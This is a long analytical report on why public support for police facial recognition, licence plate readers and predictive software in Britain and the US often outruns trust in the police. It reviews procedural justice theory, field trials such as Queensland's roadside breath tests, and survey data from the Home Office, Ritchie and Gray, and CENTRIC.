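# Public acceptance of algorithmic policing without trust, and what procedural justice research predicts

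## The tools, and what acceptance, trust and legitimacy mean

Algorithmic policing is police use of software that predicts, identifies or ranks people or places to guide coercive action such as stops, patrols and arrests. In January 2026 the psychologists Kay Ritchie, of the University of Lincoln, and Katie Gray, of the University of Reading, surveyed 1,001 people across England and Wales about facial recognition. Almost 80% were comfortable with police using it to search for people on a watchlist, a list of people the police want to find, but only about 55% trusted the police to use it responsibly. If everyone answered both questions, at least roughly a quarter of the sample was comfortable with this use but did not report trusting the police to use the technology responsibly.

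Procedural justice research, which traces public support for the police to how fairly officers treat people, seems to predict that support and trust rise and fall together. Some of the gap may come from wording. The comfort question named a purpose that few people would object to, while the trust question covered everything the police might do with the technology. But much also depends on which tool people have in mind and what they think "trust" refers to.

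### What the tools do

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers and scores how similar it is to other faces. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, distinguishes three police uses in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

In live facial recognition, officers mount a camera on a van or a lamppost, and software compares the face of every passer-by with a watchlist. If a similarity score passes the threshold the force has set, an officer gets an alert, compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach. The software deletes the biometric data of everyone who does not match. Many of the resulting stops do not lead to an arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws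 for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

Retrospective facial recognition starts with an image of a past event, such as a still from CCTV or a doorbell camera. A trained operator runs it against custody photographs, looks through the most similar faces and passes any likely match to the investigating officer, who makes further checks and may arrest. The person in the photograph may not learn of the search until they are arrested, if at all.

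In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone in person, and a phone app searches stored images for the same face. The purpose is to identify people who cannot or will not give their names. In one Home Office example, officers used the app on a suspected shoplifter who had given false details, then arrested him. In another, they used it to find out where a drunk man lived and took him home. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that people in Britain do not generally have to identify themselves to the police unless they have broken the law, so the app gives officers a form of identity check they did not have before.

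Automatic licence plate readers are roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles, read the plates and check them against lists of vehicles the police are looking for, such as stolen cars. When a plate matches, police can send a patrol to stop the driver. The cameras also store where and when each vehicle passed, so an officer can later look up the movements of a car that was not on any list at the time.

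Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Jillian Snider divides it into place-based and person-based prediction in the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. Place-based prediction relies on crime clustering in a small number of places. Software uses past incidents to identify the blocks where more are most likely, and commanders send patrols there. The coercion is indirect, since streets with more officers tend to have more stops. Person-based prediction uses lists or risk scores to identify likely offenders or victims, and the police may then visit, watch or stop them. The Open Rights Group's British campaign *End Pre-Crime* objects that people face police action although they have committed no crime.

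Identification and prediction tools go wrong in different ways, so trusting one means something different from trusting the other. If facial recognition picks out the wrong man, he can show the officer his passport to prove the mistake. He can't disprove a forecast about his street in the same way, because the forecast is a probability and can be sound even if no crime occurs that day.

### How widely police use them

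Every police force in England and Wales runs retrospective searches. POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, reports that there were 252,798 searches in 2024 and that the Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records. Live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024.

Live scanning has spread since then. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it. *England*, an article published some months later by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, lists 14. In November Kent Police took camera vans to Chatham (Crow's Nest, 2026), and Avon and Somerset Police (2026) scheduled a first deployment in Bath. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, first used live recognition at a protest in May. Statewatch reports 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026. Its figure of 44 arrests from those scans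 is hard to believe, because the Home Office counts 173 arrests from one set of cameras in Croydon, in south London, between October 2025 and March 2026.

More than 470,000 people walked past those Croydon cameras, which hung on lampposts, and there was about one arrest for every 2,700 passers-by. The Metropolitan Police plans similar cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported weaker results from London's rail police, who scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The government is still buying more vans, but its figures are inconsistent. In January it announced an increase from ten to 50, and in November the Home Office spoke of tripling the fleet.

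Operator-initiated recognition is still used on a small scale. South Wales and Gwent have used it for some time. The Metropolitan Police has begun a six-month trial with 100 officers, which Privacy International (2026) publicised in late November, and Crow's Nest reports that the image database behind it holds one million custody pictures. Big Brother Watch found that black and Asian people accounted for almost one in four uses in South Wales, against 7% of the resident population. The burden of the tool therefore falls unevenly, but the group's statement has no figure for the people whom officers had reason to speak to, so we cannot tell how much of the disparity comes from the app and how much from whom officers approach.

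American plate readers operate on a larger scale. According to *20 Billion Scans a Month* (2026), an article on DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, one company, Flock Safety, had more than 120,000 cameras making 20 billion scans a month by September 2026. The same site's *120,000 Plate Readers* (2026) puts the network in 49 states by December. IBTimes UK's *Flock Camera Captured 1.6M Images in 21 Days* (2026) describes one recovered camera that had logged about 50,200 vehicles in three weeks, or about 2,400 a day.

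Opposition has grown along with the network. The anti-surveillance group Secure Justice counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 (TechSpot, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, 2026). Diaz (2026), in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, reported that some of the cities were switching to other suppliers, so dropping Flock did not always mean rejecting plate readers.

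Predictive software is the hardest of these tools to count, partly because it needs no camera or sign in the street. The British government has promised a public register of the AI that police forces use, but no further details had emerged when Statewatch wrote about it in 2026. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), opened on 25 November, follows a government complaint that forces adopt new technology unevenly. The number of forces using predictive software could therefore be much higher or lower than public debate suggests.

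### Acceptance, trust and legitimacy

Acceptance is a person's stated support for a police tool, comfort with it or toleration of it. It does not imply trust or informed consent. In Ritchie and Gray's survey, only around 10% of people felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when the police use facial recognition, so most of those who were comfortable with it lacked that confidence.

Trust is the expectation that the police will act competently, fairly and with good motives when people cannot check what they do. So a resident who supports the cameras only because an outside auditor reads the logs is relying on the auditor, and may not trust the police at all.

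Surveys of trust are also easy to misread when they differ in what they ask people to trust. A person can trust the police in general, trust the police with a given tool, or trust the tool itself to give correct results. In the questionnaire for the Home Office's *Public Attitudes to Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, respondents could tick any or all of three separate concerns: distrust of how the police would use the technology, doubts about its accuracy, and worries about its bias. Ritchie and Gray's 55% measures trust in the police with a tool, which may be higher or lower than trust in the police in general. Someone may trust the officers who answer a burglary call but doubt that they would resist searching a record of everyone's car journeys. Someone else may think officers are prejudiced and hope that a camera leaves them less room to act on their prejudice. With a product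 like Flock's, people may also trust or distrust the company that holds the data, and a city that changes supplier may be expressing distrust only of the company.

Trustworthiness is whether the police deserve people's trust, whatever people believe. Crow's Nest reported in November 2026 that four officers had faced charges or resigned over misuse of plate-reader data. A resident who missed the news would trust the local department as much as before, even though it had been less trustworthy than the resident supposed since the misuse began. Access logs and disciplinary records sometimes reveal such a drop in trustworthiness, which opinion surveys cannot detect.

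Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the police have the right to hold power and ought to be obeyed. It differs from trust because it concerns the standing of the institution, not only how its officers are likely to behave. A driver who expects the officer behind him to be rude and unfair can still think he ought to pull over.

Normative legitimacy is whether the police have that right by a justified standard such as law, rights or accountability. A poll can't establish it unless one first argues that majority support is the right standard. The two kinds of legitimacy can differ, as with police facial recognition in Britain. Public support is high, but no Act of Parliament deals specifically with police use of the technology, and forces rely on common law, general statutes and guidance. In November 2026 the Home Office promised a specific law and a watchdog that could ask a court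 to stop a force from using a tool. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, gave public confidence as one reason for the change. Public confidence bears on perceived legitimacy, while normative legitimacy depends partly on whether the watchdog will have the staff, access and will to take a force to court. The new law could easily increase one more than the other.

### Four residents

The definitions are easier to judge against cases. Suppose four people live in a town where the police have just put up live facial recognition cameras.

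Ruth supports the cameras and trusts the police. She clearly fits the definitions, but she would fit them whether or not her views were justified. If an officer has secretly added a former partner's face to the watchlist, the force does not fully deserve Ruth's trust, but she would give the same survey answers.

Des supports the cameras but distrusts the police. Officers have stopped his sons several times for no reason that he could see, and he expects them to do it again. But somebody robbed his mother last winter, and he wants the man caught. His views are consistent, because he expects some misuse and thinks the tool is worth having anyway. It is less clear whether he sees the police as legitimate. He may think that the police have a right to stop people and that these particular officers abuse it. Or he may think that they have lost the right, and want the cameras because nobody else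 will catch robbers. He could say "yes" to the cameras in a survey in either case, so support for a tool is poor evidence of perceived legitimacy.

Helen opposes the cameras, although she trusts the police. She sat as a magistrate for years and thinks the local officers are honest. She worries that the software will give them wrong faces and that honest people believe machines. If a pollster asked her whether she trusts the police to use facial recognition responsibly, she could reasonably answer "yes", because they will mean well, or "no", because nobody can do good work with a bad tool. Of two people with exactly her opinions, one could be counted in the 55% and the other not. The definition of trust doesn't remove this ambiguity, because it includes competence, and an officer's competence with a tool depends partly on the tool. Trust in the police to use a tool therefore can't be wholly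 separate from trust in the tool.

Tom objected to the cameras, went to the public meeting and signed the petition, but they went up anyway. Now he walks under them twice a day, and if a pollster asked, he would probably call himself "fairly comfortable" because he no longer feels much about them. This is resignation, which means going along with a practice because objecting seems pointless. Acceptance includes toleration, so Tom counts as accepting the cameras, as Ruth and Des do.

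That result is awkward, but if we narrowed "acceptance" to exclude Tom, nobody could measure it by asking people whether they are comfortable, as Ritchie and Gray did. It seems better to keep the broad meaning and also ask everyone it covers whether they would take the cameras down if the decision were theirs. Tom would, and Des would leave them up.

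## Procedural justice theory and the evidence for it

Officers stopped Des's sons for no reason he could see, and he distrusts the police. According to procedural justice theory, the stops probably caused his distrust, and he would trust the police more if officers explained themselves and listened, even if they didn't catch more robbers. The theory began with the study of courts.

### From the courtroom to the street

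In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker staged legal disputes in the laboratory, separating control over the decision (who settles the case) from control over the process (who presents the evidence and arguments). People were often content to leave the decision to a judge as long as they could present their own case, and they thought better of such a procedure even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker argued that people want control over the process because it gives them a better chance of a fair result.

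The chance to influence a decision can't be the only reason people think a procedure is fairer when they have a say. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students could comment on their work target only after the experimenter had set it. Their comments could not change the target, yet they thought the procedure was fairer than students who had no say did.

Tom Tyler, a psychologist now at Yale Law School, applied the idea to the police and the courts. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. Their moral views and their belief in the legitimacy of the authorities were better predictors of whether they obeyed the law than their fear of punishment was. In 2003 Jason Sunshine and Tyler reported two surveys of New Yorkers. The fairness of police procedures influenced perceived legitimacy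 more strongly than the risk of getting caught, the police's record against crime or the even distribution of police services. Legitimacy in turn predicted whether people obeyed the law, helped the police and backed policies that would give the police more power.

The last of those findings is directly relevant to facial recognition, which gives the police more power. If the finding holds generally, people who doubt the legitimacy of the police should be reluctant to give them new tools.

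Governments have adopted the theory. Vaughn, Feigenberg and Luben (2021), in *Procedural Justice Training for Police*, note that President Obama's 2015 task force made legitimacy the first pillar of policing. Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues (2025), in *‘To whom am I speaking?’*, write that inspectors in England and Wales treat procedural justice as vital to judging a force's legitimacy.

### The four elements at a traffic stop

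Researchers usually divide procedural justice into voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial*, a US government profile of an Australian experiment, describes how officers tried to convey each to drivers they had stopped for a breath test.

Voice is the chance to speak and to have the officer listen. The Queensland officers asked drivers for ideas about preventing crime and suggestions about what the police were doing. At an ordinary stop, an officer could give a driver voice by letting her explain why she was speeding before he decides whether to write a ticket. Neutrality means deciding by rules and facts, in the same way for everybody, and letting people see this. The Queensland officers did this by telling drivers that the stops were random. Respect covers courtesy and concern for people's rights, and the officers showed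 it by thanking drivers for their time and praising something they had done right. An officer has trustworthy motives if he is trying to do the right thing and takes people's needs into account. The Queensland officers conveyed such motives by saying they worried about drunk drivers hurting themselves or others.

The elements of procedural justice overlap with each other and, more awkwardly, with the outcomes they are supposed to produce. The Queensland researchers measured fairness partly with the item "I felt that the police officer was trustworthy", so part of any strong correlation between fairness and trust comes from asking much the same question twice.

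### From fair treatment to obedience

Suppose an officer stops a woman for a broken brake light, shows her the fault, listens to her and sends her off to a garage. MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, describe two steps that should follow. First, she notices that he was fair, trusts him and does what he asks. Then, if the theory is right, her trust extends to the police as a whole and she comes to see their authority as legitimate, so she reports crimes, helps with inquiries and obeys the law even when nobody is watching.

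Each link can fail separately. The officer may treat the driver fairly without her noticing, because she is late for work and hears only that she has to pay. She may like the officer but still think the rest of the force is awful. Or she may think the police are entirely legitimate and keep speeding.

Perceived legitimacy is hard to measure. Researchers now commonly ask people whether they feel a duty to obey the police even when they disagree with them, and whether the police share their sense of right and wrong, which researchers call normative alignment. Sunshine and Tyler also counted trust in the police as part of legitimacy, so their surveys can't show that trust leads to legitimacy. Treating legitimacy as a survey score is also open to challenge. The criminologists Anthony Bottoms and Justice Tankebe describe it as a continuing dialogue between those who hold power and those subject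 to it.

### Why fairness should matter so much

The usual explanation for why people can value a hearing that changes nothing is that fair treatment is a sign of their standing in a group. Bradford and colleagues explain that many people see the police as representatives of a group they care about, such as the nation or the local community. An officer who listens to a man shows him that he belongs to that group and matters in it, while one who searches him without a word suggests the opposite, which can hurt even if the search takes only a minute and he loses nothing. On this account, courtesy can win obedience with little effort, and the psychologist Robert MacCoun has warned that authorities could exploit it.

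According to Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, people who see a fair process also infer that the officer is at least trying to do the right thing, so they react less harshly when he fails. Hobson and colleagues add that people seldom see how the police treat anyone else, so they may judge whether the police distribute stops and help fairly by how an officer treated them.

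The rival, instrumental account holds that people judge the police by results, such as whether crime falls, officers catch offenders and their own case turns out well. It also holds that people obey the law when the risk of punishment outweighs what they could gain from crime. On this account, Des would trust the police once they found the man who robbed his mother. The two accounts lead to different policies. Tyler et al. (2015) criticize governments for spending large sums on surveillance and punishment with mixed effects, and recommend building public trust.

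Surveys mostly favour the fairness account. MacQueen and Bradford say that people care about effectiveness but that it usually predicts legitimacy less well than fairness does, with a possible exception for some developing countries. György Gajduschek argues from Hungarian surveys, in an analysis summarised in the digest *New Developments in Procedural Fairness* (2017), that sanctions play a crucial part in whether people obey the law, and doubts that Tyler's theory applies outside the English-speaking world. That doubt seems too strong, since the review *Procedural Justice in Policing* lists supporting studies from China, Israel, Slovenia and South Korea. But *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice* (Chan and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 123 studies with 200,966 participants, found a stronger correlation between procedural justice and perceived legitimacy in more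 developed countries and among younger people. Social identity accounted for part of the correlation, which fits the idea that people see fair treatment as a message about belonging.

### Bounded authority

The four elements don't cover when the police should leave people alone. An officer could search a stranger's bag politely, impartially and with good intentions, and many people would still say he had no right to do it. In *Bounded Authority*, Trinkner, Jackson and Tyler (2018) concede that a reader of the earlier literature could conclude that anything the police do is acceptable if done respectfully and impartially. They therefore add people's sense of where, when and over what the police may properly use power.

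These limits differ from the legal ones. The US Supreme Court has allowed officers to stop and frisk people on the street since 1968, but some people who live with the practice think the police have no right to do it. In other cases the public may want more than the law permits, as in the "Dirty Harry" problem that Trinkner and colleagues describe, where people want officers to break the rules for a good end. So people may think a police tool is out of bounds even if a court has ruled it lawful.

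Trinkner and colleagues analysed a 2012 survey of 1,603 American adults. They combined people's views of police treatment, decision-making and respect for the limits of their authority into one index of appropriate police behaviour. Respect for limits contributed most (a weight of 0.46, against 0.38 for fair decisions and 0.26 for respectful treatment). The index accounted for 55% of the variation in whether people thought the police shared their values, and for 50% when the researchers left limits out. It accounted for only 21% of the variation in how far people felt a duty to obey the police.

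These weights are uncertain. Trinkner and colleagues expected the three judgements to be so closely correlated that it would be difficult to tell their effects apart. They also had no established questions about limits, so they wrote three of their own, on whether the police follow the law, respect people's rights and arrest people for no good reason. The question about arrests could equally measure unfair decisions, and the one about the law measures lawfulness, which bounded authority is supposed to go beyond. None covers places or parts of life that the police should keep out of. The survey therefore supports the broad claim that people care about more than police manners, but it is weak evidence about how much limits matter compared with fairness.

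### What happened when officers changed their behaviour

Most of this evidence comes from surveys that ask people only once what they think of the police. In a field trial, researchers change what officers do in randomly chosen places and measure whether people's opinions change.

*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports the first such trial, run at roadside breath tests in Queensland. The tests suited an experiment because thousands of drivers went through nearly the same encounter. The researchers randomly assigned 30 roadblocks to the usual test, which took less than 20 seconds, and 30 to a longer conversation. Officers holding the longer conversation had a cue card covering the four elements, and a supervisor checked that they used it. Drivers received 21,000 questionnaires and returned 2,762, or 13.2%.

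Drivers who had the longer conversation rated the stop as fairer and were more satisfied with the police. The standardised difference (*d*) in satisfaction, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers, was 0.18. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. At 0.18, a randomly chosen driver from the longer conversations would be more satisfied than one from the usual tests about 55 times in 100. For reported compliance with the officer's instructions, *d* was only 0.07.

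In the group with the longer conversation, 17.4% said that the stop had changed their views of the police in general, compared with 12.5% of the others. As CrimeSolutions points out, the question allowed only "yes" or "no", so the answers don't show whether those views had improved.

MacQueen and Bradford tried to repeat the experiment in Scotland during the police's Christmas road safety campaign of 2013–14. Officers there can't breath-test drivers at random, so their stops were longer and more varied. The officers objected to a script, so they got a list of key messages instead, along with a leaflet to hand out. The researchers matched 20 road policing units into similar pairs and assigned one unit in each pair to the new approach. They collected questionnaires before and after it began, and compared how responses changed in the two groups.

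The intervention seems to have backfired. Drivers' ratings of fairness and their satisfaction with the stop fell relative to the control units, although these effects were significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The effects on general trust in the police and perceived legitimacy were not significant. The estimates for all seven outcomes were negative. MacQueen and Bradford suggest that the messages may have made the stops too long or made the officers sound scripted, but they did not measure either.

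The evidence is thin. Only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires came back, and 39% of those came from two units, both in the control group. Scottish officers were also already good at procedural justice. Before the trial, researchers had watched them explain stops and reassure worried drivers, and at least 80% of the answers to every question about the stop were favourable. The new approach failed to make the stops seem fairer, so we can learn a good deal from the trial about leaflets and checklists but rather little about how fairer stops would affect legitimacy. Posch later reanalysed the Scottish data, together with several online experiments, using causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and concluded that procedural justice is central to how contact with the police affects legitimacy. However, this method assumes that nothing unmeasured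 influences both the intermediate step and the outcome, and a driver's mood could easily do so.

The most ambitious trial so far, reported in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022), covered 120 crime hot spots in the United States, 40 each in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. Each hot spot was a single residential street block. The researchers randomly assigned half of the blocks to officers who had taken a 40-hour course in procedural justice, and the other half to officers with half a day's training in policing hot spots. The 28 officers patrolled the blocks for nine months in each city.

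To test whether the course had changed officers' behavior, observers who did not know which training each officer had received rode along on 129 shifts and coded 508 interactions with the public. Officers from the long course were fairer overall (*d* = 0.39), were much less often disrespectful (*d* = −0.51), and made over 60% fewer arrests. During the trial, reported crime on their blocks was 14% lower relative to the other blocks. Afterwards the difference was 10% and no longer statistically significant. Calls to the police about crime did not differ significantly in either period.

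Residents noticed some of this. Compared with people on the other blocks, they became less likely to say that the police harassed people on their street (*d* = −0.47) or used too much force (*d* = −0.34). But their ratings of police fairness and legitimacy hardly changed. Average legitimacy ratings changed by less than 0.02 points on a four-point scale in both groups, whether the questions were about the police on the block or in the whole city. Weisburd and colleagues say that their findings do not support the process model, in which fair conduct produces legitimacy.

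One reason may be that trained officers accounted for only about half of the police time on these blocks (48% to 61%, depending on the city). The rest came from colleagues answering emergency calls. Many of the residents surveyed may also never have spoken to a trained officer.

The trial could also have missed a small effect. Weisburd and colleagues estimated that they could detect effects as small as about 0.2, which looks optimistic. Their own result of 0.34 for excessive force was significant on a one-tailed test, which checks for a change in one direction only, but would not have been on a two-tailed test at the 5% level. For legitimacy, the margin of error on *d* is roughly ±0.36, so the trial could have missed an improvement as small as the one in Queensland drivers' satisfaction, though a large improvement is unlikely.

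Other trials follow a similar pattern. In a Turkish trial that Vaughn and colleagues describe, drivers thought better of the officer who had stopped them but not of the police in general. The systematic review *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* pooled studies of police schemes that used at least one of the four elements or set out to improve legitimacy. The schemes had positive, statistically significant effects on satisfaction, confidence, compliance and cooperation. Only the effect on legitimacy, though also positive, was not significant. Fairer officers seem to leave people happier with the encounter, but the evidence that they change people's views on the right of the police to hold power is much weaker.

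Online experiments give stronger results than field trials, partly because they use stronger contrasts. In *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, participants saw either fair or unfair police conduct. Those who saw fair conduct rated the legitimacy of the police at 3.28, and those who saw unfair conduct rated it at 2.80, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The gap in trust was larger still. Field trials can rarely use deliberately unfair officers, so they compare fair officers with ordinary ones, who are often reasonably fair already. Unfair treatment may do a lot of damage, while extra courtesy does only a little good.

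### The dispute over cause

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that research had not shown that the chain was causal, and they repeated the argument in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020) after reviewing newer studies. They accept that people who think the police are fair also tend to think they are legitimate, and that people who think the police are legitimate tend to obey the law. But they doubt that changing how officers behave would change how legitimate people think the police are or how much they obey the law.

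Several other explanations could produce the same correlations. Trinkner et al. (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, raise the possibility that people who already think the police are legitimate are more likely to see officers' conduct as fair, or that law-abiding people tend to see the police as both fairer and more legitimate. There is some direct evidence for the first explanation. In *Examining the Links Between Procedural Justice, Bounded Authority, and Legitimacy*, 830 adults judged the same staged traffic stop. Those who already regarded the police as legitimate tended to see the officer as fairer and as keeping better to the limits of his authority. His conduct can't explain the difference, because everyone judged the same stop. Participants' views of the stop also affected how legitimate they found him, so influence may run both ways.

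Nagin and Telep mainly argue that people's views of the police come from a lifetime of history, culture, neighbourhood and family, and that one roadside conversation has little influence by comparison. They reject some readers' interpretation of their criticism as a complaint about too few randomised trials. If they are right, Des's opinion of the police has as much to do with what his father told him as with the officers who stopped his sons. They also doubt that police legitimacy has much to do with serious crime, because laws against robbery and assault have a legitimacy that doesn't depend on what people think of the police.

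Tyler replied at the time that the research was good enough to proceed with reform, citing experiments and other causal studies from outside policing. *New Developments in Procedural Fairness* describes the exchange as a disagreement over whether to wait for better causal studies in policing itself. Vaughn and colleagues similarly argue that researchers have found much the same effects in laboratories, workplaces and courts, and that nobody has shown that the police are an exception.

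The police may be a special case, though, because most people seldom deal with an officer, whereas an employee usually sees her manager every day. Fair encounters with the police therefore have less chance to have a cumulative effect. Vaughn and colleagues themselves found that training officers had mixed results, and that few of the findings had been repeated across studies.

Studies that follow people over time should help to show which came first. Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 64 studies and concluded that belief in legitimacy does promote compliance. Perceptions of fair treatment predicted compliance only weakly, and not reliably in the studies that followed the same people. The link from legitimacy to compliance therefore holds up better than Nagin and Telep's criticism would suggest. But the theory's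 practical promise depends on officers creating legitimacy by treating people well, and the evidence from field trials is weakest for that step.

Nagin and Telep think the police should still care about fairness, because decent treatment has value whatever it does to crime. This seems right.

### An officer and a person

Procedural justice theory works best for face-to-face encounters in which someone with power deals with someone without it, and that person forms a view of how it went. Researchers have extended it to people without such experience by asking them how the police treat others in their neighbourhood. In a study of young people that Vaughn and colleagues cite, these general impressions mattered more than the respondents' own dealings with officers, though they were still impressions of officers dealing with people.

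The theory gives less guidance on whether an encounter should have happened. Thacher argues in *The limits of procedural justice* that the research has obscured moral questions, and that a tactic that wins compliance still needs moral and legal scrutiny. The concept of bounded authority partly answers this objection, but it captures where people think the limits of police authority are, and they may be wrong.

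Even the questionnaires used to measure procedural justice depend on an encounter with an officer. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues measured fairness at roadblocks in Queensland with seven statements, including that the officer listened, was polite and had been fair in deciding to stop the driver. Drivers who had been through a roadblock could respond to all seven, but someone who walks past a live facial recognition camera without triggering an alert meets no officer and could not respond to any.

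## How far acceptance runs ahead of trust in surveys

Pollsters have asked thousands of people whether they support facial recognition cameras and whether they trust the police. They usually publish the answers as two separate percentages, which don't show how many people support the cameras without trusting the police. The Home Office is an exception because it published support for facial recognition at each level of trust in the police.

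### Supporters who distrust the police

The figures come from *Public Attitudes to Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, a survey of England and Wales that the Home Office commissioned in January 2025. Researchers invited 9,676 people aged 16 or over, chosen at random from a panel that recruits its members by address, and 3,920 gave usable answers online. Because the invitations were random, the sample should represent the public better than online polls of volunteers do. Still, people who distrust the police may be less willing to fill in a government questionnaire, and nobody knows how the 60% who didn't take part would have answered.

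Overall, 64% supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it, with a margin of error of about two points. Most of the support was mild, as 14% supported it strongly and 49% tended to support it. Support fell steeply as trust fell. The last column shows each group's size multiplied by its rate of support.

| Trust in the police | Respondents | Support facial recognition | Implied supporters |
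|---|---|---|---|
| Completely | 298 | 81% | 241 |
| Somewhat | 2,386 | 72% | 1,718 |
| Not very much | 900 | 46% | 414 |
| Not at all | 306 | 30% | 92 |

The bottom two rows contain 1,206 people who distrust the police, and about 506 of them (42%) support the tool. The whole table has about 2,465 supporters, so roughly one in five distrusts the police.

This calculation applies weighted percentages to raw group sizes. The Home Office weighted the percentages to match the population by age, sex and region, but the raw counts come from a sample in which the researchers deliberately recruited extra people from ethnic minorities and South Wales. The error is probably small. Whatever the weights, support among all those who distrust the police must lie between 30% and 46%. If they made up 28% of the population instead of the 31% in the raw counts, their share of all supporters would be 18%, and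 if they made up 34%, it would be 23%.

Support rises with trust here, as procedural justice theory predicts, although a simple table can't separate trust from related factors such as age. The last row fits the theory less well. Among people who did not trust the police at all, 30% supported facial recognition, only 39% opposed it, and nearly a third took neither side. The group is small, so the 30% could be off by about six points.

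In the Home Office survey, a good deal of acceptance came without trust, but acceptance did not exceed trust overall. About 69% of respondents trusted the police completely or somewhat, while 64% supported facial recognition. Around 13% were like Des, supporting the tool without trusting the police, and around 19% trusted the police without supporting the tool. Many of this last group were undecided rather than opposed like Helen.

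Ministers have blurred the difference between support and trust. The foreword to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* addresses public trust by citing signs of public support, and calls this survey encouraging. The survey is good evidence of support, but about three in ten of its respondents distrusted the police.

Respondents could also tick benefits and concerns from a list. The most common benefits were that the technology makes it easier to catch criminals (75%) and to find vulnerable or missing people (71%), but only 23% said it made them feel safer. The most common concern was that somebody might misuse or hack it (68%). That option covers both misuse by officers and hacking by outsiders, so it can't measure distrust in the police. Next came false identification (49%) and a lack of control over what data the police collect (46%),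 while only 20% ticked bias.

People aged 55 and over and white people were more likely to support police use of facial recognition, while those aged 16 to 34 and black people were more likely to oppose it. Asian respondents were more likely to say the police should never use live facial recognition to find suspects. People from ethnic minorities were also more likely to say they would avoid, or consider avoiding, an area with live cameras. Overall, 4% would stay away and another 17% would consider doing so or cutting their visit short. The Home Office warns that other variables may explain these differences between groups, and the published figures do not show how much of the ethnic difference would remain among people with the same level of trust.

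### Comfort and trust in 2020 and 2026

Ritchie and Gray asked about trust in the police to use facial recognition responsibly, which is closer to the matter in dispute than trust in the police generally. In their January 2026 figures, published through the University of Reading, almost 80% of respondents were comfortable and about 55% expressed trust. Between about 25% and 45% were therefore comfortable without expressing trust. The share would be about 25% if everyone who trusted the police was also comfortable, and about 45% if everyone who didn't express trust was comfortable. The two percentages alone can't narrow this range.

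In 2020, comfort was 79% and trust was 63%, so the same reasoning gives a minimum of 16% and a maximum of 37%. The gap was smaller because trust was higher; comfort was almost the same. The surveys can't show that people like Des have become more common, because the two ranges overlap and the true share could have been 30% in both years. The samples were also different people, so the surveys can't show that anybody changed their mind.

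The samples differ too. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* (Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues, 2021) describes the earlier sample as 1,107 people from across the UK, with an average age of 34, who volunteered through two websites that pay small sums for online tasks. The 2026 survey left out Scotland and Northern Ireland. An eight-point fall in trust is more than chance would normally produce between random samples of this size, but the 2020 respondents were volunteers, so some of the fall may come from who took part.

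The 2020 questionnaire used a six-point scale without a midpoint, and the researchers counted answers of 4, 5 or 6 as comfortable or trusting. Someone who gave a 4 for comfort and a 3 for trust would count as comfortable but not trusting, although the two answers differ by only one point. Some of the people in this group probably have only a mild reservation about the police and a mild liking for the tool.

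The trust question may also have measured acceptance. One of the most common reasons people gave for trusting the police to use the technology responsibly was that it benefits the security of society. That is a reason to want the technology, but it has little to do with whether officers will use it responsibly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of attitudes to AI, found that researchers also often use terms such as acceptance and trust interchangeably. If some respondents said they trusted the police only because they liked the tool, the real gap in 2020 was wider than 16 points.

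Acceptance does not exceed trust for every police use of the technology, so we should be wary of speaking of a single gap. In another 2020 result from Ritchie and colleagues, only 19% of British respondents were comfortable with police using it to search for people who are not on a watchlist, while 63% of the same respondents trusted the police to use it responsibly.

### Thirty-two uses of police AI

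CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the largest of these surveys. CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, questioned 10,114 people across the UK, aged 14 and over, through an online panel between April and June 2025. It found that 61.3% supported police use of AI and 53.3% trusted the police to use it accountably, so at least 8% supported it without expressing trust.

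That minimum is much lower than Ritchie and Gray's 25%, and the questions may account for much of the difference. CENTRIC asked about AI as a whole in both questions, whereas Ritchie and Gray's comfort question named a popular purpose. CENTRIC also offered a neutral answer, which about a fifth of respondents chose on each question. CENTRIC's panel was rather young, with 12.9% of respondents aged 65 or over, against about 21% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. Older people tend to be more supportive of police technology, so CENTRIC may have understated support slightly.

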